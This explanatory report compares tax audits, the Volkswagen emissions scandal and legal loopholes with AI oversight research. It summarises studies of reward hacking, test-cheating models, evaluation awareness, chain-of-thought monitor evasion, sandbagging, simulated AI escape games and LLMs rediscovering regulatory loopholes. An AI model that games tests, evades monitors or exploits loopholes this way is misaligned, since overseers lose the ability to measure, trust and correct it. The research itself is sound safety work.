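This example uses invented figures and assumes that taxpayers are indifferent to risk. Suppose that a taxpayer caught evading has to pay the tax plus a 75 percent penalty. The chance of being caught is 30 percent, but spending $50,000 on concealment lowers it to 3 percent. Evading an amount of tax T with a probability p of being caught gains the taxpayer T × (1 − 1.75p) on average, before any spending on concealment. Ordinary evasion is therefore worth 0.475T, and concealed evasion is worth 0.9475T − $50,000. Concealment is worth the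 expense for anyone evading more than about $106,000 of tax.

If the tax authority audits twice as many people and both chances of detection double, ordinary evasion now loses money, since 1 − 1.75 × 0.6 is −0.05. Concealed evasion is worth 0.895T − $50,000, which is still a profit for anyone evading more than about $55,900.

| Tax evaded | Ordinary evasion, 30% detected | Concealed, 3% detected | Ordinary evasion, 60% detected | Concealed, 6% detected |
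|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $9,500 | −$31,050 | −$1,000 | −$32,100 |
| $80,000 | $38,000 | $25,800 | −$4,000 | $21,600 |
| $1,000,000 | $475,000 | $897,500 | −$50,000 | $845,000 |

The extra audits lead the smallest evader to stop evading. The person evading $80,000 used to do it openly but now buys concealment, so their chance of being caught falls from 30 percent to 6 percent even though the authority audits twice as often. The largest evader was already buying concealment and loses about 6 percent of their expected profit.

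*Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution*, which three of the study's authors wrote for Equitable Growth to summarize an earlier draft, concludes that higher audit rates for the rich may have a limited effect on their own. Better audits could do more. If specialists could detect concealed evasion 60 percent of the time too, nobody in the table would profit from either kind. However, the full study adds that more sophisticated audits could encourage even more sophisticated concealment, if anyone sells it.

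The model doesn't include the source of concealment, but the price of concealment is a natural way to represent skill. If a much more capable adviser, human or otherwise, could provide the same protection for $5,000, concealment would be a better choice than ordinary evasion for anyone evading more than about $10,600. After the doubling of audits, that threshold would fall to about $5,600. At that price, methods that only the rich can now afford would become worthwhile for less wealthy people, such as a dentist.

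Concealment also affects whom the authority chooses to audit. In a related model by Guyton and colleagues, a tax authority has a fixed budget, and concealment makes the rich more expensive to audit. The authority then does best by auditing fewer of them.

### Is skill really the cause?

The limits described in the paper apply to the IRS's random audits of individuals from 2006 to 2013, and not necessarily to random audits in general. The auditors were generalists following standard procedures, which could change. Banks abroad did not have to report Americans' accounts to the IRS until 2014, and the IRS has since received some of the missing information.

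This is a serious objection to using the study as evidence about a capability gap, in which information and budget are equal by definition. An auditor who never receives the foreign bank's records lacks information, and one with no time to open the company's books lacks budget. Rich taxpayers are also not necessarily more skilled than the IRS's staff, though they have the money to hire people who are.

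Interviews with auditors suggest that all of these problems are present at once. For its report *Opportunities Exist to Improve IRS High-Income/High-Wealth Audits* (2024), GAO, Congress's audit office, held ten discussion groups with IRS staff who audit wealthy people. Every group complained about returns with too many related companies and trusts, sometimes hundreds of them, and about having to close audits before examining every sign of trouble. The average audit of someone with an income of $10 million or more took 44 hours, too little time for even a highly skilled auditor to examine a hundred companies properly. But the groups also described problems with skill. Eight of the ten complained of insufficient training, and eight said they couldn't always get help from specialists.

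If skill matters, better auditors should recover more. GAO has some evidence of this from two programmes that the IRS started in 2020, when the Treasury told it to audit at least 8 percent of people with incomes of $10 million or more. In their first two years, the new programmes' auditors recommended less than a tenth as much extra tax per audit as other auditors did at similar incomes. In the programme run by the division for large businesses, auditors recommended $62 of tax per hour in 2021 and $210 in 2022, compared with $5,752 and $29,055 for other audits at this income level. IRS officials blamed inexperienced staff, and also said that simple cases with nothing to find close first. The results were preliminary, so the true difference is probably smaller.

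The record of experienced specialists is less clear. The IRS's Global High Wealth programme audits people with assets and income in the tens of millions. According to GAO, its audits produced less recommended tax per hour than other audits of people with incomes above $10 million in nine of the eleven years from 2012 to 2022. In 2012 the figures were $1,269 and $7,822 per hour. The specialists were ahead in 2020 and 2021. Their audits may take longer because these taxpayers have the most complicated affairs. The taxpayers may also owe less or hide things better, and recommended tax per hour can't distinguish an honest taxpayer from one who has fooled the auditor.

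Audit results for large partnerships are also puzzling. The S Corporation Association (2024), a trade group, quotes official findings that more than 80 percent of the IRS's audits of large partnerships between 2010 and 2018 changed nothing, and that the changes in the rest averaged minus $264,000. But Guyton and colleagues cite work by Hess and others estimating that audits of partnerships with several layers of ownership bring in $20 for every dollar they cost, twice as much as audits of simple ones. So some of the complicated structures apparently do hide unpaid tax, and the IRS can find some of it.

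Auditing rich people is still worthwhile. TIGTA (2024), the US Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that audits by the IRS's small-business division yielded four times as much per return, and twice as much per hour, for incomes of $10 million or more as for incomes between $400,000 and $10 million. The less wealthy group averaged about $31,000 per return, according to Government Executive's *Tax audits for some millionaires may be more effective* (2024). How the IRS selects returns to audit also matters. In an earlier report, TIGTA estimated that the IRS lost $121.5 million in potential assessments over two years after it scrapped a dedicated strategy for high-income audits and relied more on a general scoring formula. That estimate does not account for staff departures or diminishing returns.

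*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that audits still constrain evasion. It finds that a dollar spent on audits initially brings in $2.17 on average. Audited taxpayers also pay more in later years, and this is worth at least three times the initial revenue. An extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth by income yields more than $12 in total, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half. A check can therefore be an excellent investment even if it weakens as evaders become more capable than auditors. The extra revenue may, however, come mostly from the kinds of evasion that auditors know how to find.

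The IRS's capacity to do this work has shrunk. GAO reports that one division lost more than half of its main staff for high-income audits between 2010 and 2023. The audit rate for partnerships and S corporations fell by more than 80 percent between 2011 and 2019, to about one return in 2,000. Congress gave the IRS $45.6 billion for enforcement in 2022 but has since taken most of it back. In the first half of 2025, the agency lost about a quarter of its employees. A smaller staff would find less from the same evaders, so if auditors find less in the returns of 2025 and 2026, that will not show that evaders have become cleverer.

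American tax audits therefore fail in roughly the way the proposed sorting predicts, and they fail worst where taxpayers have the best advice. The evidence isn't enough to determine how much of this is due to skill and how much to secrecy and money. The schemes that auditors failed to recognize are the strongest evidence for skill, while the company accounts they didn't open are hardly evidence for it at all.

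### Measuring the exhaust

A case from outside tax shows how an overseer can catch a gamer without understanding the method. To sell a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that the car met a limit on nitrogen oxides, harmful gases in the exhaust. The test was a fixed driving routine in a laboratory, and Volkswagen programmed hundreds of thousands of its cars to recognize it.

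In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen a legal notice describing how its software detected emissions tests. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure. When these matched test conditions, it ran the pollution controls in full. On the road it turned them down, and the car emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

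The official testers had the right car and measured it accurately. Repeating the test would have produced the same good results. Someone inspecting how the car achieved those results would have had to find a few suspicious instructions in the engine's software and work out what they were for. Any fixed test has this weakness if the gamer, whether a carmaker or an AI system, can recognize the test.

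Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned them to test three diesel cars with portable equipment. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was generally within it. The engineers were not looking for cheating, and their results, published in 2014, did not explain why the Volkswagens emitted so much.

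The regulators didn't know why either. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and issued a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The EPA and California then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it could explain the results, and Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after that. The regulators had noticed the harm, traced it to a manufacturer and penalized it before they understood the scheme.

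Measuring an outcome directly takes less skill than inspecting the method behind it. More ingenious engineers at Volkswagen would not have changed the emissions readings taken on the road, as long as the cars still polluted as much and couldn't detect the measuring equipment.

Taxation has a rough equivalent in third-party reporting. American employers tell the IRS what they pay each worker, and the random auditors found only 0.2 percent of wages missing from tax returns. The figure was 37 percent for the income of sole proprietors, about whom the IRS receives little outside information. A computer can compare the employer's number with the worker's, so the check doesn't depend on knowing evasion techniques.

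The measurement has to be independent, though. A partnership also reports its owners' income to the IRS, but an owner who controls the partnership controls the report. There also has to be an outcome to measure. An instrument can measure the nitrogen oxides leaving a tailpipe whatever the software does, but no instrument could have shown how much stamp duty Parliament meant the buyer in Regent Street to pay.

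## Experiments in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones

Experiments with AI can show more precisely than tax audits how much less effective an overseer becomes as the gamer becomes more skilled. In tax audits, the effect of skill is hard to isolate because taxpayers with cleverer advisers also have more money and more places to hide it. With AI, researchers can have one language model try to do something undetected while another tries to catch it, then replace either with a stronger or weaker model. They call the wider subject scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task.

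Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurement in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had 14 language models play four games of deception and detection against each other, and fitted curves for how the overseer's chance of winning depends on both sides' ability.

### From ability to the chance of winning

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, turn a difference in skill into a probability. If the overseer's rating at a game is G and the evader's is H, the overseer wins with probability

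P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

When the ratings are equal, the overseer wins 50 percent of the time. If the evader leads by 400 points, the overseer's chance drops to 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the evader leads by 800 points, it drops to 1/101, or about 1 percent.

These points measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They modelled skill at each game as a line that is flat for models too weak to play, rises through the middle range, and flattens again once extra general ability no longer helps.

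The slope of the middle part of the line determines how much a capability gap matters. If the two sides start even and the evader gains 400 points of general ability, the overseer's chance of winning depends on how much of that gain carries over to the game. It falls from 50 percent to 9 percent if the evader's skill at the game also rises by 400 points, and to 36 percent if it rises by only 100. If the line is flat, the chance stays at 50 percent. The same gap between the same two models can therefore weaken a check greatly on one task and barely affect it on another.

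### Four games

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers act as overseers and try to work out through discussion and voting which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who can't see the source text decides between them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a working program and another has to say whether the program contains one. In Wargames, a simulated crisis, an AI tries to escape human control while the overseer tries to stop it, and another model narrates.

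In three of the four games, stronger models gained more as overseers than as evaders, the opposite of what we would expect if oversight simply eroded as models improved. Debate was the clearest case, since stronger models were better judges but not better debaters.

Backdoor Code was the exception. There, the evader's skill rose faster with general ability, but mostly because weak models often failed to produce a hidden flaw that worked. The overseer was as likely to find a working flaw written by a strong model as one written by a weak model, so the stronger models were apparently no better at hiding flaws.

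Oversight skill that rises steeply with general ability helps only if the overseer's general ability rises too. Suppose that 400 points of general ability add 400 points of skill for an overseer but only 100 for an evader. If the two start evenly matched and both gain 400 points of general ability, the overseer's chance of winning rises to 85 percent. If only the evader improves, as when the overseer is a human inspector whose abilities stay the same, that chance falls to 36 percent.

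### Chains of overseers

An overseer could also supervise a much stronger system through intermediaries. In nested oversight, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, people trust the second system and use it to oversee a third, and so on up to the system they wanted to supervise.

Every step has to succeed, because a system that fools its overseer would then supervise the next one. The probabilities multiply, so four steps that each have a 90 percent chance of success have a 66 percent chance overall. But each step covers a smaller gap. The table applies the formula of Engels and colleagues to a total gap of 800 points, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides.

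| Overseer's advantage when both sides are equally able | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% |

Nesting helps a lot if the game favours the overseer, for example when lies are easier to spot than to tell. If the game favours neither side, each extra step adds another opportunity to fail.

With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps for each game, the estimated success rates for oversight were 51.7 percent in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. All four rates decline when the overseen system is stronger. The judge in Debate barely did better than guessing, since a coin toss would be right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games.

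A developer may also have to repeat the exercise with every new generation of systems. If a single failure means losing control permanently, a 90 percent chance of success each time gives about a 48 percent chance of getting through seven generations.

These percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The games are simplified, and the models deceived because they were instructed to, whereas a model trained to deceive might be better at it. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, which is only a proxy for ability. The experiments date from early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all of the ones tested. The strongest model tested was only 274 points above the weakest, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines. A model that oversees well in one game may also not do so in another. The finding that the slope varies between tasks, and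 sometimes favours the overseer, is more likely to last than any of the success rates.

### Debates before a weaker judge

Most of the follow-up work in 2026 has been on debate. Researchers hope a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument unaided will recognize it when a rival points it out.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge saw only the proposer's defence. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

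The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of treating them as testimony. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But in one of the successful pairings, the judge benefited even though it could solve only 12.5 percent of the logic puzzles and the proposer could solve 62.5 percent.

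These models weren't learning to fool the judge. A harder test is to train a model on the judge's verdicts, which rewards it for exploiting any weakness it finds in the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with mathematics problems whose correct answers they knew but did not use for the reward. The judge was a smaller model that never changed.

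When the solver was trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is metric gaming. Adding a critic, which was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost, kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when an answer checker replaced the judge.

Kenton and colleagues also made the judge weaker and changed nothing else, and the model learned to game it faster. This is unusually direct evidence that inspection works less well as the capability gap between the model and its overseer grows. However, they could compensate for the weaker judge by adding another round of argument.

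The critic also needed supervision, because an AI that helps the overseer may game the metric itself. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but prevented critics from explaining complicated errors. In a similar experiment by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

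Human judges may benefit from debate more reliably than weaker AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while questioning a single AI consultant did not improve it. When the researchers used weighted voting to combine several people's verdicts on the same debate, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

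That is a real improvement, but a single judge still chose the wrong one of two possible answers about two times in five. Among AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from about 85 to 90 percent, while the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

The best format may depend on how wide the capability gap is between the judge and the advisers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. The paper reports that this format beat debate by 6.3 percent on average for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones, who could apparently learn something from the conflict.

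### When ability is not what the overseer lacks

Some oversight failures look like the result of a capability gap but have another cause. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied misconduct that shows up only when someone compares two runs of a system, such as a model behaving differently when it believes nobody is watching. A record of one run may look exactly the same whether or not the model is doing this.

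For an overseer who sees a single record, and who faces clean and bad cases equally often, the best possible accuracy is

½ + ½ × TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the records of clean and bad conduct are. It ranges from 0, where the records are identical and even the best overseer can only guess, to 1, where they never overlap and perfect accuracy is possible.

When TV was 0, nine AI monitors could only guess. When TV was 1, a simple mechanical check scored 100 percent, but the monitors averaged 60.9 percent. The more capable monitors did not do noticeably better, although a sample of nine models can reveal only a large effect. Telling the monitors what to look for closed 61 percent of the shortfall. In another test, monitors that imagined a second run for comparison did no better than chance, while monitors given a real second run and a rule for comparing the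 two reached 90 percent. The strongest monitors were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones might need less help. Still, much of the tested monitors' trouble came from missing information and procedure, which an overseer can supply without becoming more capable.

Noticing the gaming may not be enough either. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) simulated the sale of a used car whose transmission was about to fail. The seller knew this and had instructions to conceal it. A small AI monitor read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when the seller was hiding something. The warnings led more buyers to walk away, but less capable buyers often still accepted a bad deal because they couldn't use the warning to make a sensible counter-offer.

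In this small study, the monitor was in some cases less than a hundredth the size of the seller. It could contribute only because it had access to the seller's reasoning, and it is now uncertain whether overseers will keep that access.

### A model too dishonest to measure

The most capable systems in use in 2026 have already proved difficult to test. In June, the evaluation organization METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR's usual measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need.

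Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested in the same way. The estimate depended almost entirely on how the testers counted these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
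| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It relied on the general trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The testers had caught the model cheating, but the cheating still kept them from measuring its ability well. An overseer in this position doesn't know how wide the capability gap is.

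METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, and that OpenAI had itself detected and reported incidents. It would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, testing before release can't distinguish this from a real improvement, and an outsider would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers against treating the arrangement as formal oversight.

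### Models that recognize a test

Language models can often recognize when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They can do this without being programmed to, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers had to program to recognize an emissions test.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured evaluation awareness in 15 models, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activity and checking how well it separated test prompts from ordinary ones. The separation improved with model size, following a power law.

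Later work gives clearer evidence that models can tell when they are being evaluated than that this ability grows steadily with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compared models within the same family. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the classifier's score fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest, where 0.5 is guessing. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score rose and fell as the models got larger. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a score above 0.7 in all six models it examined, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the leading models can often detect evaluation.

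A model can recognize a test without cheating on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also describes work by Hua and others, who trained a model to act differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

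A test can become uninformative when the model recognises it as a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to know it was being evaluated. The model may have behaved well, but the evaluator could no longer use its behaviour in the test to predict its behaviour elsewhere.

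### Reasoning that is harder to read

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read it and may find a plan to cheat before the model carries it out.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that this advantage had shrunk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The trade publication Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on such control, up from 16.1 percent for Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

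OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could be because Astra behaves better or because it is harder to monitor. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, as does the fact that its evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

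A model's design, as well as its capability, may make its reasoning hard to read. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the model repeatedly before it writes anything. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed weren't sure that this had made Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

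Developers can also train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model's written reasoning to retain information about what the model will produce. The method substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, including some that had been under pressure to evade a monitor. It uses no feedback from monitors, so it doesn't teach the model to fool a particular one.

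### Giving the overseer AI as well

Overseers can partly control the size of the capability gap, because they can use AI systems themselves. A tax inspector can use one to read a return, and a legislature can use one to search a draft law for loopholes. The relevant gap is then between the gamer and the overseer with that help. In debate, the critic can be a copy of the model under inspection, so it improves as the model does.

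This works only if the overseer can use the help. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic was useless to a judge who didn't check its claims. The helper must also have an incentive to expose the gaming. A critic rewarded for defeating the solver has that incentive, but it has an equally strong one to mislead the judge, and giving a copy of an untrustworthy model a different job doesn't make it trustworthy. Nested oversight tries to avoid this problem by using a weaker system that people already trust, but this leaves a capability gap between overseer and overseen at every step.

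The overseer also needs access to the evidence. A developer can choose whether to keep a model's reasoning readable and whether to let outsiders inspect its internal records. Even the most capable AI available won't help a tax office much if the office sees only the finished return.

Finally, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organization's capacity to oversee from the oversight it achieves, which can be lower because of cost or negligence. OpenAI says it monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, which takes significant computing power. Debate and related protocols are much further from routine use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

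## Rules that anticipate loopholes and standards applied afterwards

An auditor looks for gaming that has already happened, whereas a legislature can try to prevent it through the wording of the law, mainly by writing rules or standards. A rule settles what the law requires before anyone acts, for example by taxing every building sold for more than £250,000 at 5 percent. A standard, such as "no transaction without economic substance", leaves a court to decide afterwards what the law requires.

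*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice largely as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out in advance what the law should require. Standards cost more to use, because anyone who wants to obey one has to predict what a court would decide, and the court then has to decide it. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, because finding out what it requires costs less.

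The better choice therefore depends on how often the conduct occurs. Suppose, to use invented figures, a rule costs £2 million to write and £1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs £200,000 to write and £50,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall from the 37th case onwards. Ordinary property sales are common enough to justify a rule. Contrived partnerships like the one in Regent Street are rarer and more varied, so a standard suits them better.

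This calculation assumes that a legislature can foresee loopholes if it spends enough on drafting. That may not hold when the gamer is more capable than any drafter the legislature can hire.

### Thinking of the loophole first

To close a loophole in advance, the drafters have to think of it before the gamer does, and the gamer needs only one that they missed. Suppose that a new tax rule contains 20 possible loopholes. If the drafters find each one with probability d, and the gamer independently finds each one with probability g, the chance that the gamer finds at least one open loophole is

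1 − (1 − g(1 − d))^20

| Drafters find | Gamer finds | Chance that the gamer gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 90% | 17% |

Even when the two sides are equally good at finding loopholes, the gamer usually wins. However, the formula assumes that the loopholes the drafters missed are no harder to find than the others, which is probably too pessimistic. At the opposite extreme, the drafters find every loophole up to some level of difficulty. A gamer of equal ability then finds no loopholes they missed, but even a slightly more capable one can. Real rules probably lie between these extremes, failing occasionally against gamers of equal ability and more often as the gamer's advantage grows.

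The legislature can also amend the law. If gamers find one new loophole a year and closing it takes 18 months, an average of 1.5 loopholes are open at any time. If they find one a month, the average rises to 18, even though the drafters work as fast as before.

US export controls on computer chips show how this works between fairly well-matched sides. In October 2022, the government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia then sold China a version with slower connections, the A800. A year later the government dropped the connection test and tightened the other limits, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with them. In April 2025 the government required a licence for that one too. Nvidia didn't have to outwit the regulators to find these openings, because the limits were public.

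A rule also reflects its drafters' ability at the time they wrote it, while gamers keep improving. The relevant capability gap is therefore between the drafters at that time and whoever is reading the rule now.

### Why people leave many loopholes alone

Legal scholars call the use of such gaps regulatory arbitrage. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes it as targeting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Since it can be so profitable, why isn't there more of it?

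Victor Fleischer's "Regulatory Arbitrage" (Texas Law Review, December 2010) identified several limits on the practice. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), these are legal constraints, transaction costs, and professional, ethical and political constraints. For a buyer trying to avoid stamp duty, this could mean that a court rejects the scheme, that the extra partnerships cost too much or interfere with the business, or that a respectable lawyer won't put their name to it. The buyer may also think the scheme is wrong, or fear that Parliament will change the law in response.

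A more capable adviser reduces some of these obstacles, most clearly transaction costs, but not others. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports that an expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each of 36 tax strategies that were already public. Many such experts charge more than $1,000 an hour. At that price, much badly drafted law is safe because exploiting it would save too little to justify the fee. If an AI system could do the work for a few dollars, people would look for loopholes in laws that no determined lawyer has ever tested. A skilled adviser may also find a version of the scheme that disrupts the client's business less.

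Political constraints depend more on whether the public finds out. Professional constraints depend on the adviser having a licence to lose, and ethical ones on the adviser having a conscience. An AI system has no licence, but its developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, and experiments have tested how well this training works with loopholes.

### A language model rediscovers old loopholes

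Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model would find loopholes without being told to look for them. They built 72 simulated settings, each with regulations, a role for the model and a scoring system. For 32 of these, they took real regulations that lawmakers or institutions had amended to close loopholes, and removed the amendments. One of these covers trading by company insiders, and another covers a bankruptcy manoeuvre called the Texas two-step. The other 40 settings contain loopholes that the researchers planted. Twenty of them involve realistic institutions, and the other twenty move the same problems to invented worlds.

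The main experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model whose weights are public. It had ten rounds of training in each setting, and each round worked as follows:

1. Qwen read the regulations and the scoring system, and wrote six plans for getting a high score.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out the consequences and awarded points. Qwen could not see the list or the rules that determined the consequences.
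3. The training rewarded plans that scored higher than the others, with a bonus for beating the best score so far. A plan that broke one of the added restrictions got nothing.
4. Gemini wrote a new restriction, or patch, to close each loophole that had worked, and the next round began with the patches in force.

Liu and colleagues then compared Qwen's strategies with the historical amendments. The strategies exploited 61.25 percent of the loopholes that the amendments had closed (recall), and 90.85 percent of the strategies matched a real amendment (precision).

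They also gave other methods the same budget of 60 plans per setting. Plain sampling drew all 60 from the untrained model. Repeated prompting showed the untrained model the growing list of patches, and evolutionary search combined and altered its best plans. The table shows the recall of each method.

| Method | Historical settings | Realistic settings with planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
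| Plain sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The small untrained model already found more than half of the historical loopholes, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. The untrained model's success is perhaps the more worrying result. Training was not the best method in the settings with planted loopholes, and it did worse than plain sampling in the invented worlds.

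Training did seem to teach some general skill. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the historical settings alone, and its best version had a recall on the planted loopholes more than 15 points higher than that of a model trained directly on the settings with planted loopholes.

The model's refusals offered little protection. It often refused when the researchers told it to hack the system and find a loophole, but almost never when they asked only for a high score, though it produced the same sort of strategy. When asked to criticize its own loopholes, it recognized only 37 percent of them as exploitative.

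### Did the model know the answers already?

Qwen may have read about many of these loopholes before the experiment, since the historical ones are all on public record and some are famous. In a setting about airline tickets, one plan recommended buying a cheap ticket with a connection in the city where the traveller wants to go and skipping the second flight. The plan called this by its usual name, "hidden city" ticketing, and also advised travelling with hand luggage only and not linking frequent flyer accounts to such bookings. That plan alone matched nine of the ten amendments.

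The invented worlds partly answer this objection, because models found between 51 and 61 percent of the planted loopholes there without the names and institutions that could prompt recall. Memory therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a planted loophole may be easier to find than one that real lawmakers overlooked.

An AI judge also decided whether each strategy matched an amendment. On a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with the researchers' final human labels on 93, while two human annotators agreed with each other on only 83. But the judge can give too much credit to broad strategies or miss fine legal distinctions. Gemini also awarded the points, and no regulator or court examined the plans. Liu and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence of a mechanism rather than a measure of real economic harm.

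In one case, the patches that Gemini wrote in response to Qwen's plans roughly followed the history of the law. The Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984, which regulates competition between branded and generic medicines, let a branded manufacturer delay a generic rival's approval for 30 months by suing over a patent. Some manufacturers obtained several delays in a row, until Congress limited them to one in 2003. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that another tactic, paying rivals to stay off the market, could be challenged under competition law. Gemini's patches came in the same order, then went on to reforms that Congress has discussed but not enacted. Congress took 19 years to make the first of these changes, while the simulation took only a few rounds.

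### Patching and the ability of each side

Liu and colleagues extended five of the historical settings to 100 rounds to see whether the patches would eventually close every loophole. The model kept finding new ones, 65 for airline tickets and 64 for medicine patents. Many patches blocked the wording of a plan without removing what made it profitable, so the model wrote plans that sounded more compliant and worked in the same way. Raising the simulated penalties up to twentyfold delayed the model's first success but had little effect on the total number of loopholes it found.

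The patches still had some effect. Scores peaked early in most settings, and by the final round four of the five settings had no acceptable plan. A gamer that keeps finding loopholes but gains less from each one is under some constraint, even if the process never stabilizes.

The experiment provides less evidence on whether greater ability helps the gamer. Four other models of various sizes found between 46 and 52 percent of the historical loopholes. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 9 billion. The main model, with 30 billion, did better than all four, but it comes from a different generation, so size may not be the reason. Liu and colleagues say their results don't establish a scaling law, and they did not test the leading commercial models.

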